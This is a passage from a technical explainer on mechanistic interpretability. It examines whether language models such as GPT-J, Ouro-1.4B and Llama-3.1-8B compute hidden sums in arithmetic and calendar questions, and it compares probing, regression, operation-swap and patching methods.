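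1. **Decodability.** Average the states for each value of the concept and find the directions along which the averages differ. Keep those that stand out from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels.
2. **Shape.** Within those directions, fit six named shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix. Select the best one if the data favour it over a plain cubic curve by a factor of about 150 or more (a difference of 5 in the natural logarithm).
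3. **Ownership.** Remove all the directions found for a list of related concepts, fixed in advance, and fit again. For the sum, the list contains the two operands. The concept owns the shape if its advantage over the cubic curve grows, and has inherited it otherwise.
4. **Causal use.** Replace the part of the state that lies in the shape's directions with its average over all problems. The output must change by at least 0.5 logits more than when the same is done to random directions.

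The first stage is a random-label control, which filters out very little. Without preprocessing, 1,445 of 1,620 cells (89%) passed it. Across all three kinds of preprocessing, 1,330 cells reached the ownership test, and 253 (19%) passed. Only 46 met all four criteria, which also required the strictest grade of evidence for the shape. For the sum, only ten cells received an ownership verdict. Three passed, but none of those met all four criteria. None of the 88 shapes for carries or the 129 for the digits of the answer passed the ownership test.

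The ownership test is correct when the state encodes the operands additively. Such a state varies only along directions that belong to one operand or the other, so removing those directions leaves no information about the sum.

But a computed sum can also count as inherited. Suppose the state holds nothing but the computed total, as a position along a direction **u**:

$$\mathbf{h}=(a+b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

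The average state for a given *a* is then *a***u** plus a constant, so the first stage assigns the direction **u** to the operand, and removing the operand also deletes the sum. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this removal can delete directions that belong to the concept itself. A sum stored on a circle of period 10 is safer because, as *b* runs from 0 to 99, the points for *a* + *b* go round the circle a whole number of times and average to zero, so the operands' averages contain none of it. For sums, this test therefore works on the circular part, as the operand-only baseline does.

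The zeros for carries and answer digits follow partly from the test's design. When two numbers are added, the carry from the units column depends only on the total of the two units digits, which is on the carry's list of related concepts. The average state for each carry value is therefore a weighted average of the states for those totals, so removing the totals removes the carry too. A shape also counts as inherited if it survives the removal but loses some of its advantage, so the figure of 81% inherited doesn't mean that related concepts fully account for those shapes.

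A list that is too short creates the opposite error. In GPT-J at layer 20, the total of the two tens digits met all four criteria. Its shape's advantage over the cubic curve, measured in natural logarithms, rose from 29,580 to 55,758 when Kumar and colleagues removed the two digits, and averaging out the shape's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. They interpret this as a code for the column total that the two digits don't explain. But the list for this concept contains only those digits. It leaves out the answer GPT-J is about to write, which is close to ten times the column total, so the answer's directions stayed in the state. To show that the shape belongs to the column total, one would have to remove the answer's directions too.

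## How can a computed sum be told from a mixture of the operands?

A probe that beats the operand-only baseline has found something in the state that depends on both operands jointly, but this need not be their sum. Suppose a model places the offset at angle *x* and the prompt month at angle *y* on a circle, and its neurons multiply the two codes together. The state then holds products such as cos *x* cos *y* and sin *x* sin *y*, which a linear probe can combine in two ways:

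$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \cos(x-y)=\cos x\cos y+\sin x\sin y$$

One combination gives the position of the sum and the other gives the position of the difference. A probe can read both equally easily, although the model has computed neither.

If a model's state held a random vector for each pair of operands, a probe could read any function of the pair from it, including arbitrary ones like the four random functions that Shalev Merin could read in Qwen2.5-7B. A readable sum is therefore evidence of addition only if the sum is easier to read from the state than other functions of the same operands, or if the readable result changes from the sum to the difference when the question changes from addition to subtraction.

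### Removing the operands by regression

One approach is to subtract everything the operands explain separately and look at what remains. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, the original title of their paper on circular features, call this explanation via regression. It reverses the usual direction of a probe. A linear regression predicts the state from functions of the prompt that the researcher chooses:

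$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{A}_n+\mathbf{B}_m+\mathbf{C}_r+\mathbf{e}$$

Here **A**ₙ is a vector for each offset, **B**ₘ is a vector for each month or weekday in the prompt, **C**ᵣ is a vector for each correct answer, and **e** is the unexplained remainder. The researcher fits the operand terms first, inspects the remainder, and adds terms until little of it is left.

The weekday prompts read "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with offsets from 1 to 7. Similar prompts about months use offsets from 1 to 12. Engels and colleagues took the states of Mistral 7B at the last token of the 49 weekday prompts, after layer 25 of 32. The directions in which these states varied most showed no obvious pattern in the answer. After the regression removed the operand terms, the answer weekdays formed a clear circle, in order, along the two main directions of the remainder.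 This circle explained a growing share of the states' variance from layer 17 to layer 29.

An additive operand code could not produce the circle, because the regression would have removed it completely. An arbitrary mixture is also unlikely to produce it. On the weekday grid, the part of the state that depends jointly on the operands can vary in 36 dimensions. These split into six equal groups, one for each of these combinations of the weekday's number *m* and the offset *n*, taken modulo 7: *m* + *n*, *m* + 2*n*, ..., *m* + 6*n* (the last is the same as *m* − *n*). If each pair of operands had a random vector, the variance in this part would spread about evenly over the six groups, so the group for the sum would hold only about a sixth of it.

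The same calculation helps interpret another of their results. They fitted the outputs of individual attention heads with and without the answer term, and reported that the term added almost nothing before layer 25. Since the state already holds the answer by layers 20 to 25, they concluded that the MLPs compute it. The next table gives some of their *R*² values and adds the share of the remaining variance that the answer term explains. For an arbitrary mixture on a full grid, that share would be 6/36 (17%) for weekdays and 11/121 (9%) for months.

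| Task and head | *R*², operands only | *R*², operands and answer | Answer's share of the remainder | Arbitrary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, layer 21, head 26 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 21% | 17% |
| Weekdays, layer 28, head 18 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 56% | 17% |
| Months, layer 17, head 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | about 0% | 9% |
| Months, layer 19, head 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 43% | 9% |
| Months, layer 28, head 18 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 45% | 9% |

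The table leaves out the models' names because the published names seem to be switched for one of the tasks. The heads listed for Mistral on weekdays largely match those for Llama 3 8B on months, and the heads listed for Llama 3 8B on weekdays largely match those for Mistral on months.

The weekday head in layer 21 gains about what an arbitrary mixture would give. The month head in layer 19 gains far more, an exception to the claim that heads before layer 25 carry almost nothing about the answer. But even the late heads don't clearly do better than a mixture of Fourier products. Such a mixture puts half its variance in the sum and half in the difference, so it would produce an answer share of about 50%. A second regression with a term for the difference would settle whether the late heads do better than that mixture.

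These regressions include a term for the answer weekday or month, not the running sum. As a plain number, the running sum is already part of the operand terms, so regressing them out removes it too.

### Comparing codes of *a* and *b* with a code of *a* + *b*

Kantamneni and Tegmark compare fits similarly for addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, but they judge each fit by its effect on the model's output. They fit the state at the last token with helix(*a*) + helix(*b*), with helix(*a* + *b*), or with all three helices. They then run the model on a problem with a different first number, replace its last-token state with the fitted version of the state from the original problem, and measure how much the score of the original answer rises. A fit that describes a lot of variance but misses information the model uses to produce its answer would do badly on this test.

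At some layers of GPT-J, a fit by helix(*a* + *b*) alone, which uses nine functions of the sum, did better than keeping the 27 directions in which the states varied most. From layer 14 to layer 18, a code of *a* + *b* accounts for more and more of what the MLPs contribute. From layer 19 on, it fits less well, and the MLPs act more directly on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier MLPs build the sum's helix and the later ones translate it into an answer.

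They fitted the input of each of 4,587 influential neurons with terms in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* to see what the MLPs take as input. The operand terms dominate up to layer 18, and the *a* + *b* terms dominate after that. They compared only the periodic terms, which avoids the overlap between the linear terms. With the fitted inputs, the neurons kept roughly 75% of the performance they gave with their actual inputs.

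These fits include a term for *a* + *b* but none for *a* − *b*. If a neuron responded to the product cos *x* cos *y*, half of its variance would match the sum and half the difference, but the fit could capture only the half that matches the sum. Adding a difference term would be an easy way to check the neurons in layers 14 to 18, where a mixture is most likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model forms the sum from such products, but they could not isolate the calculation. They also found that helix(*a* + *b*) has less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

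In plain addition the sum is also the answer, so any model that answers correctly must represent it by the end. The informative result is therefore the timing. The sum's code builds up over several layers before the MLPs mainly write to the output.

### Swapping the operation

A model may favour sums over differences for reasons unrelated to the question. Shalev Merin tests for this with twin problems that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 24 more stickers" and "took 24 of her stickers". If the model performs the operation in the question, the state should favour *a* + *b* in the first twin and *a* − *b* in the second.

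The procedure starts by subtracting each family's average state and regressing out the copied operands, along with the answer where it could confuse the result. The states are then grouped by the value of a label, such as (*a* + *b*) mod 5, and the group averages are used to predict the states in other families. The share of the remaining variance that they explain is the label's score. Write *S*(*a* + *b*) and *S*(*a* − *b*) for the two scores. On plus problems,

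$$D_+=S(a+b)-S(a-b)$$

and on minus problems,

$$D_-=S(a-b)-S(a+b)$$

Each of these is the lead of the needed combination over the other one. Their average measures how far the state follows the operation:

$$I=\frac{D_++D_-}{2}$$

A fixed preference for differences lowers *D*₊ and raises *D*₋ by the same amount, so it cancels in *I*. The next table shows this for three hypothetical states, with scores as percentages of the remaining variance. *N* is the average score of the needed combination, which is *a* + *b* on plus problems and *a* − *b* on minus problems.

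| Imaginary state | Plus problems, sum / difference | Minus problems, sum / difference | *D*₊ | *D*₋ | *I* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for differences | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, plus 4 points that follow the operation | 7 / 5 | 3 / 9 | +2 | +6 | 4 | 8 |
| Stronger preference, plus 3 points that follow the operation | 4 / 5 | 1 / 8 | −1 | +7 | 3 | 6 |

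In each row, *I* recovers the part that follows the operation. A state passes Shalev Merin's test if *I* is at least 0.30 of *N*, the confidence interval for *I* lies above zero, and *D*₊ and *D*₋ are both positive. The second state passes with a ratio of 0.50, while the third has the same ratio but fails because *D*₊ is negative. Requiring both *D*₊ and *D*₋ to be positive brings back some of the preference that *I* was designed to cancel. This makes the test stricter, but it can miss a computed value in a state with a strong fixed preference.

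### Where the bar of 0.30 comes from

A mixture can partly follow the operation by accident, for instance if the model mixes "plus" in with the two numbers. To measure how much, Shalev Merin built 420 sets of synthetic states. Each set contained copies of the inputs and one kind of mixture, but no term for the sum or difference. The mixtures included products of random codes, products of Fourier features, random neural networks and a random vector for each pair of operands. The largest ratio of *I* to *N* in any set was 0.19. Shalev Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to get the threshold of 0.30.

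None of another 420 synthetic sets passed, which would be unlikely if the true rate of false passes were above about 0.7%. This limit applies only to mixtures like the synthetic ones, and a real model may mix its operands differently.

An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, and it failed on a known case. Qwen2.5-7B was one token away from writing an intermediate result that it usually gets right. The probe's accuracy was 0.25 above the baseline from copies, but *I* was +0.017, below the required 0.05, so the test showed no sign that the model had computed the number it was about to write.

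Accuracy failed there because it was 1.00 for both the sum and the difference. If a state holds a large code for the sum and a small random vector for each pair of operands, a probe can read the difference perfectly from the small vector. Shares of variance still show that the code for the sum is large and the random vectors are small.

Shalev Merin fixed the details of the variance version before testing it on fresh cases. The test passed one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the final result of a two-step problem (*I*/*N* = 0.65) and one token before Mistral 7B wrote the intermediate result (0.48). Mistral replaced Qwen2.5-1.5B after that model answered 78% of the problems correctly, below the required 80%. In both successful controls the number was the model's next output, so they provide little evidence about whether the test can find a number that the model never writes.

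The test already works poorly three tokens before the intermediate result. The ratio there was 0.61 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 in Mistral, but the states favoured the difference even on plus problems. Like the third imaginary state, they failed on the sign of *D*₊. In the re-test of Kudo and colleagues' problems, the states also favoured the difference throughout. The swap was inconclusive at every position, with or without a written chain of thought, so it neither confirms nor rules out an early intermediate result.

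### Passes at unused positions, and one false alarm

To test a value that is never written, Shalev Merin used the five small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. An independent search found that the intermediate value the models used was held eight tokens before the answer. The swap passed at that token in all five models, but it also passed at every other position tested, including filler tokens that the models did not use for the value.

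When the swap passes at the fillers, the value does seem to be present there. A separate probe, fitted after regressing out the copied operands and the answer, decoded the value at the fillers with 0.90 to 1.00 accuracy in four models and about 0.64 in the fifth. Its accuracy for random functions of the same operands was at most 0.31. The swap never passed in control models trained on a task that did not need the value.

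The rule gave one real false alarm among 270 new synthetic mixtures made to match this task. It was a weak periodic mixture with a ratio of 0.363, just above the recalibrated threshold of 0.35. The needed combination explained only 0.09% of the remaining variance there, about a fiftieth of the smallest share in the trained models. A ratio can be large because both of its parts are tiny, so adding a minimum for *N* to the rule would be sensible.

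### An unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B

Shalev Merin's main application uses the looped model Ouro-1.4B and the word problems with the answer *a* + *b* − *c*, in which the model never writes *a* + *b*. The probe reads the state at the answer's tens digit, just before the units digit.

In two initial studies, the sum of the units digits of *a* and *b* could be read at this position, and it was easier to read than their difference in all 24 problem templates. Shalev Merin also compared the sum with 30 other combinations of the three operands' digits. The sum ranked first in one study and second in the other, slightly behind *a* − *c*. But every problem required *a* + *b*, so a fixed bias toward sums could explain why the sum was easier to read than the difference.

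A third study therefore swapped the operation, using 7,200 problems of each kind. Ouro answered 67% of the plus problems and 77% of the minus problems correctly. These are the shares of variance that remained after regression on the copied digits and the answer:

| | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Minus problems | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Random functions of the operands explained 0.1% on average. The needed combination scores highest in both rows, and the ratio *I*/*N* is 0.63, so the state passes the test.

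The carry could still have inflated this result. The tens digit reflects the carry or borrow, which differs between plus and minus problems, so a state that copied that digit would partly follow the operation. Regressing out the carry and borrow as well lowered the ratio to 0.57, still well above the threshold of 0.25 that Shalev Merin had set for this design using 270 synthetic mixtures.

The evidence is nevertheless thin. With the carry removed, the sum's lead on plus problems was only 0.1% of the remaining variance. Its interval barely excluded zero, and a 99% interval would have included it. By comparison, the needed combination explained 11% to 15% in the models that were about to write the number. Shalev Merin validated the test in other models but not in Ouro.

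### Why no label can separate the sum from the answer with a number added back

Another possible explanation for Ouro's result is that the model works out the answer, *a* + *b* − *c*, by some other route and mixes it with a copy of *c*. Adding *c* to the answer gives *a* + *b* again.

Take a problem with 57 stickers, 24 more, and 13 used, which leaves 68. The first step gives 81, with units digit 1. The answer's units digit is 8, and 8 + 3 = 11 also ends in 1. In the twin problem, 24 stickers are taken away first. The first step then gives 33, the answer is 20, and 0 + 3 is again the units digit of the first step. The two descriptions agree in every problem:

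$$(a\pm b)\bmod 10=(\text{answer}+c)\bmod 10$$

A probe is fitted to states and labels, so two descriptions that give every prompt the same label produce the same probe and the same score, whatever the model has done. A better probe or more problems can't distinguish them. Swapping the operation can't either, because the answer changes with the operation, and so does any mixture of the answer with *c*. Regressing out the answer and *c* removes their separate contributions but leaves whatever depends on the two jointly.

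The timing gives little support to the idea that the model computes the sum in a separate first step. In the second study, the sum and the answer were about equally readable after Ouro's first loop, each 0.16 above its baseline. After the second loop, the answer was ahead, at 0.53 to the sum's 0.38. Shalev Merin also trained 18 small transformers on similar problems and tracked both signals during training. A sum that followed the operation did not appear before the answer in any of them.

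The most direct check is to test the model before it has read *c*, when it cannot yet have the answer. At the end of the sentence that gives *b*, the swap was inconclusive, with *I* at 0.000. Synthetic tests indicated that a running total as strong as the later signal would probably have been detected there, so Ouro is unlikely to form a clear running total at that point. It could still add *a* and *b* later, once it has all three numbers.

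### The same limit for months

In questions about months, the running sum and the answer month are different labels, but both are functions of the same two operands. With offsets up to 12, the answer and a copy of the offset determine the sum. If the answer month's number is no larger than the offset, the year has wrapped around, and the sum is 12 more than the answer. For six months after August, the answer is 2, which is less than 6, so the sum is 14. Recovering 14 from the model's state therefore doesn't show that the model computed 14 before it computed February.

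A linear probe can use the answer month even without such a mixture, which raises the baseline for the running sum considerably. Suppose the state holds separate codes for the offset, the prompt month and the answer month, and a probe looks for the running sum on a circle of period *T*. On a full grid, the answer code explains variance that the operand codes do not, so the two shares add up. The answer's share is

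$$\frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}|\bar z_k|^2-|\bar z|^2}{1-|\bar z|^2}$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average position of the running sum on the circle over all questions with answer month *k*, and $\bar z$ is its average over all questions.

| Offsets | Period | *R*² from the operands | *R*² from the operands and the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 1–12 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
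| 1–24 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1–24 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

Period 10 is a poor choice in late layers, where the state also holds the answer, although it seemed safe when copied operands were the only concern. Sums that lead to the same month are 12 apart, which is only two steps on a circle of ten, so the answer alone is enough to roughly locate the sum on that circle. On a circle of five, the same sums are spread widely enough to nearly cancel when the offsets run to 24. Period 5 with the longer range is therefore the better test, although it includes more questions that the model gets wrong.

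An operation swap for months would compare pairs of questions such as "seven months after June" and "seven months before June". The answer month changes with the operation here too, so the regression has to remove it before the swap can provide evidence about the running sum. Even then, a mixture of the answer and the offset could pass the test. Month questions also lack the check available for Ouro, because they have no third number that arrives later. Once the model has read "six" and "August", the sum and the answer are both determined, so separating them requires an intervention that changes one without changing the other.

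## What have experiments on months, weekdays and hours found?

Calendar questions became a test case for hidden arithmetic because language models represent the weekdays and the months as points on circles. Engels and colleagues found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's state from a few directions in a large dictionary. The researchers grouped similar directions and plotted each group. In some plots, the days or months lay around a circle in calendar order.

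A model could answer a month question by rotating a point on a circle instead of adding two numbers. Take the month six months after August. August is month 8 of 12, so its point is at 240°. Six months is half a turn, or 180°, which moves the point to 420°. That is the same as 60°, the position of February. This method never produces the sum 8 + 6 = 14, and it needs no extra step to pass December. Small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number) use circles to find the result, so it was natural to expect something similar in large models.

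Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They took the state at the month's token and fitted a circle within the five directions of greatest variance. They moved the month's point to another month's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state at that token. They also tried points inside and outside the weekday circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

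These interventions show that the models read an operand from the circle, but not that they add by rotating around it. A model that converted August to 8 and then added 6 would respond in the same way. To distinguish the two methods, one has to look at the last token, where the model combines the operands.

### Where the operands become a result

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B using 288 month questions, 98 weekday questions, 1,152 questions about hours on a 24-hour clock, and 10,000 plain additions of the form "a+b=". They hypothesized that the model answers a month question by turning the month into a number, adding the offset, subtracting full years, and turning the result back into a month. Their paper is listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

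They began by copying whole states at the last token from one prompt to another. After layer 15, copying the state from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made the model answer Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. So at that layer the last token holds the offset but not yet the weekday. The attention part of layer 18 seems to add the weekday, and copying the state after that layer transfers the complete answer.

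To look inside the state, they used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. The researcher names a quantity, such as the prompt month, and the method searches for the part of the state that carries it. That part is a set of *k* perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix **R**. To patch it, one takes the state **h**ₒ from the original prompt and the state **h**꜀ from another prompt and computes

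$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{h}_o+\mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c-\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_o\right)$$

The new state agrees with the other prompt along the *k* directions and with the original prompt everywhere else. The search adjusts **R** by gradient descent, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimise

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\bigl(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbf{R}\leftarrow c}(o),\ \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow c}(o)\bigr)$$

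The first term is the model's output on the original prompt *o* after the patch from prompt *c*. The second is the output that the hypothesis predicts when the quantity *V* takes its value from *c*. If *V* is the month named in the prompt, a patch from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October. Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

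Feucht and colleagues trained each search on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512. The table gives the best results at layer 18, with up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. In the addition prompts, the two numbers replace the month and the offset.

| Questions | Month, weekday, hour or first number (before the MLP) | Offset or second number (before the MLP) | Answer (after the MLP) |
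|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Some of these test scores are lower than the paper's main text suggests. For calendar questions, it reports scores above 95% for the operands and reaching 100% for the answers. The calendar questions still show a clear pattern. Before the MLP, one can exchange the month without changing the offset. After the MLP, the score for the prompt month drops by about 80 points, to not far above the one in twelve expected by chance, and one can exchange the answer.

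In plain addition, the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP, so some of the combining probably happens earlier there.

Despite the drop, copies of "six" and "August" may well remain after layer 18, because the MLP adds to the state instead of replacing it. Changing them no longer changes the answer because the model has already used them. A probe trained after layer 18 could still read both operands, so its score for the sum still needs an operand-only baseline.

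A high score for the answer isn't proof of a computed result either. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". They found a part of the model's state that behaved perfectly as a code for "the first word implies the second". A closer look showed that it consisted of two separate codes, one for each word. Exchanging that part exchanged both words together, which also exchanged the relation between them.

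The same could happen with "six" and "August", since exchanging both copies would exchange the answer. For Llama, the drop in the month's score is evidence against this. If later layers still used a separate copy of the month after layer 18, the search for the month should have found that copy.

### Moving a month's sum into an addition

The experiments so far do not show whether the model represents the answer to a month question as a month, a number from 1 to 12 or a running sum. Feucht and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by patching between tasks. They combined the directions found for the answer in month questions with those found for the result in additions, at most 24 out of 4,096, and swapped only that part of the state.

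Suppose the patch goes from "six months after August" into "21+32=". The output depends on what the patch carries:

| What the patch carries | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the addition uses | 53 |
| The offset, in place of 21 | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| The prompt month, in place of 32 | 21 + 8 = 29 |
| The answer month | February, or 2 |
| The running sum | 14 |
| Both operands, if later layers still add them | 14 |

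Patches from month questions at layer 18 made the model output the running sum, or the running sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model never output a month, and the patch never raised the probability of one. Different sums that lead to the same month produced different numbers. For example, questions with sums of 3 and 15 did so, although the answer to both is March. If the model had computed the answer by rotating around a circle of twelve months, both sums would lie at the same point, and patching could not have produced different numbers.

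This is the paper's strongest evidence against the worry that a probe is adding the operands, because the experiment doesn't use a probe. The model's own later layers turn the patched state into a number, just as they would in an ordinary addition. Each of the two searches ran separately within its own task, and neither trained on a label such as "14" for a month question.

The result also holds for questions that the model gets wrong. For example, "Twenty months after October" has a running sum of 30, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't give the right answer, June. Patching from such questions into additions still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. This is some evidence against the possibility that the model first worked out a month and the patch combined it with the offset. The answer month and the offset do together determine the running sum, but a wrong month should usually have led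 to a wrong sum.

The last row of the table doesn't prove that the patch carried the sum, because a patch that carried both operands would also produce 14 if the model added them afterwards. One result shows that this can happen. Patching from hour questions into additions already worked well at layer 16, before the MLP that seems to do the adding. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands themselves transfer there, perhaps because hours are already written as numbers.

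For months, the patch worked best at layer 18. By that layer the operands can no longer be swapped separately, so the patch more likely carried the sum. One could test this by switching off the addition neurons described below during the month question and then patching from it. If the addition still produced 14, the patch must have carried the operands.

Patching from late layers of an hour question transfers the hour after wrapping instead of the running sum. The model therefore seems to form the sum first and wrap it later, as the hypothesis predicts.

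Patching also works in the reverse direction, from arithmetic prompts into calendar questions. A patch from "6+8=" into any month question should give February, and for months such patches succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. For all three kinds of calendar question, the success rate was at least 40% at layer 18. It fell for larger sums much as accuracy does on ordinary questions, which suggests that patched and ordinary sums go through the same conversion. Feucht and colleagues left out sums of more than two cycles, where the model often fails even without patching.

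### The extra hundred and the shifted weekdays

In these patches, when the expected number was 14, the probability of 114 also rose, and 114 was sometimes the most likely output. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, because the sums are small.

Codes on circles would produce this echo, because the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, which puts 14 and 114 at the same point on every circle. If the patch carried only the periods 2, 5 and 10, the model would also confuse 14 with 24 and 34. The patched sums came out largely distinct, so the patch must also carry longer periods or some other code for the size of the number.

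The weekday results are less consistent. With Monday as 1, patches from weekday questions into additions gave numbers that were consistently four too high, such as 10 for a sum of 6. Counting Monday as 5 removes the discrepancy. A model can use any starting number as long as it uses the same one when it turns the sum back into a day. But a steering experiment with the same model worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2.

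Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing a single shift to fit the results could not create an orderly pattern of sums, so the weekday patches are still evidence of addition. That evidence is weaker than the evidence from the month patches, where the obvious numbering worked without adjustment.

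### What happened to the circle?

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of answers directly, by training circular probes of the kind Engels and colleagues had used. They could read the named month or weekday as a circle at its own token throughout the layers. The circle for the answer appeared reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. They take this as a sign that the mechanism at layer 18 doesn't depend on a weekday or month circle.

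This absence is weak evidence on its own. The probe used only the five directions in which the states varied most, and copies of the operands may take up those directions at the last token. In Mistral 7B, the circle of answer weekdays appeared only after a regression removed the operands. Llama could have a similar circle at layer 18 that the probe did not detect. The patches that distinguish 3 from 15 are better evidence, because they depend on what the later layers do with the state.

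The findings about the two tokens are compatible. A model can represent August as a point on a circle at August's own token, convert it to the number 8 when moving the information to the last token, and represent the answer on a circle again in the late layers. If so, Engels and colleagues intervened on the input to the addition, and Feucht and colleagues intervened on its result.

### Do the Fourier probes read a sum?

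Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes on the last token of plain additions to find out how Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum, using one pair of probes for each period up to 150. They could read the sum at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and more diffusely at longer periods, including 50 and 100. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to the calendar questions. The running sums again lay on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months, 7 for weekdays or 24 for hours.

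They report no operand-only baseline for these probes, but one can be calculated from the variance formula for additive codes. Their training details say both numbers range from 1 to 199. For that range, the formula gives an *R*² of about 0.00005 at each of these six periods, and the highest value at any period between 2 and 150 is about 0.09. Copies of the operands therefore cannot explain the probes' success.

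Memorisation can't explain much of the probe's fit either. A linear probe with 4,096 weights could fit only about 10% of the variance of random labels on the 39,601 pairs of numbers. The description of the training mentions no held-out prompts, which would be a serious gap if there were only a few hundred pairs.

The operands are therefore at least "combined", as Shalev Merin puts it, but the state may hold only a mixture of them. Training a second set of probes for *a* − *b* would be a simple way to check this.

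The Fourier features of the sum start to appear around layer 15, three layers before the MLP that supposedly does the adding. At that stage, the model may have begun to add, or it may only have mixed the two numbers, which gives some reason to want a way to tell the two apart.

The probes' transfer to calendar questions makes a coincidental fit less likely, since their training data contained no months. The transfer doesn't rule out mixing, because the model could mix months and offsets the same way it mixes numbers.

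### Steering the answer along the circles

Feucht and colleagues next used the probes to change the answer. For a prompt with a running sum of 7, such as "four months after March", they might choose the target 6 and expect June instead of July. For each period *T*, the two probes give the current sine reading *ŝ* and cosine reading *ĉ*, which put the sum on a circle of radius *r*. The steering moves this point to the angle of the target sum *n*′:

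$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\left(\alpha r\sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}-\hat{s}\right)\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\sin}+\left(\alpha r\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}-\hat{c}\right)\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\cos}$$

The vectors **ŵ** are the probes' directions, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. In the experiment on months, the researchers changed the circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 together at layer 18. Averaged over all prompts, every target month received a high probability, and the same was true of the targets for weekdays, hours and additions.

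The strength was α = 10, so the steered circles were ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in a footnote to its account of the experiments. A state so unlike those the model normally produces may affect the output in ways a natural sum would not. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the circles at layer 18 do not fully override what the model computes later.

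The experiment is also limited by its targets, which for months ran only from 1 to 12. In that range the running sum and the number of the answer month are the same, so successful steering can't show which of the two the circles encode. Targets from 13 to 24 could have distinguished them, since a sum of 14 gives month 2, and 14 and 2 lie at different points on the circle of period 5. The case for a running sum in month questions therefore depends on the patches between tasks.

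### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP of layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons, and Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 of them. A neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the state and writes the product back along a fixed direction:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much of its writing direction **d** lies within the directions that the alignment search had found for addition results. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a random direction would score about 0.06. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hour neurons were among the 28.

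They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero, or kept them and set all the others in the layer's MLP to zero:

| Questions | Model unchanged | The 28 neurons zeroed | All other neurons of the MLP zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Months, offsets 1–24 | 65% | 24% | 71% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–14 | 68% | 29% | 58% | 14% |
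| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Hours, offsets 1–48 | 69% | 30% | 52% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

(The paper labels the second row for each calendar task as covering only the second cycle of offsets. The exact percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the rows cover both cycles, so the table labels them that way.)

Zeroing 28 neurons hurts performance far more than zeroing all the others in the MLP, so the loss can't be a general effect of disturbing the layer. On the full set of month questions, the model does slightly better with only the 28 left. But accuracy stays well above chance when the 28 are zeroed, so part of the model's ability must come from elsewhere. With only the 28 left, the model errs mostly when adding two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

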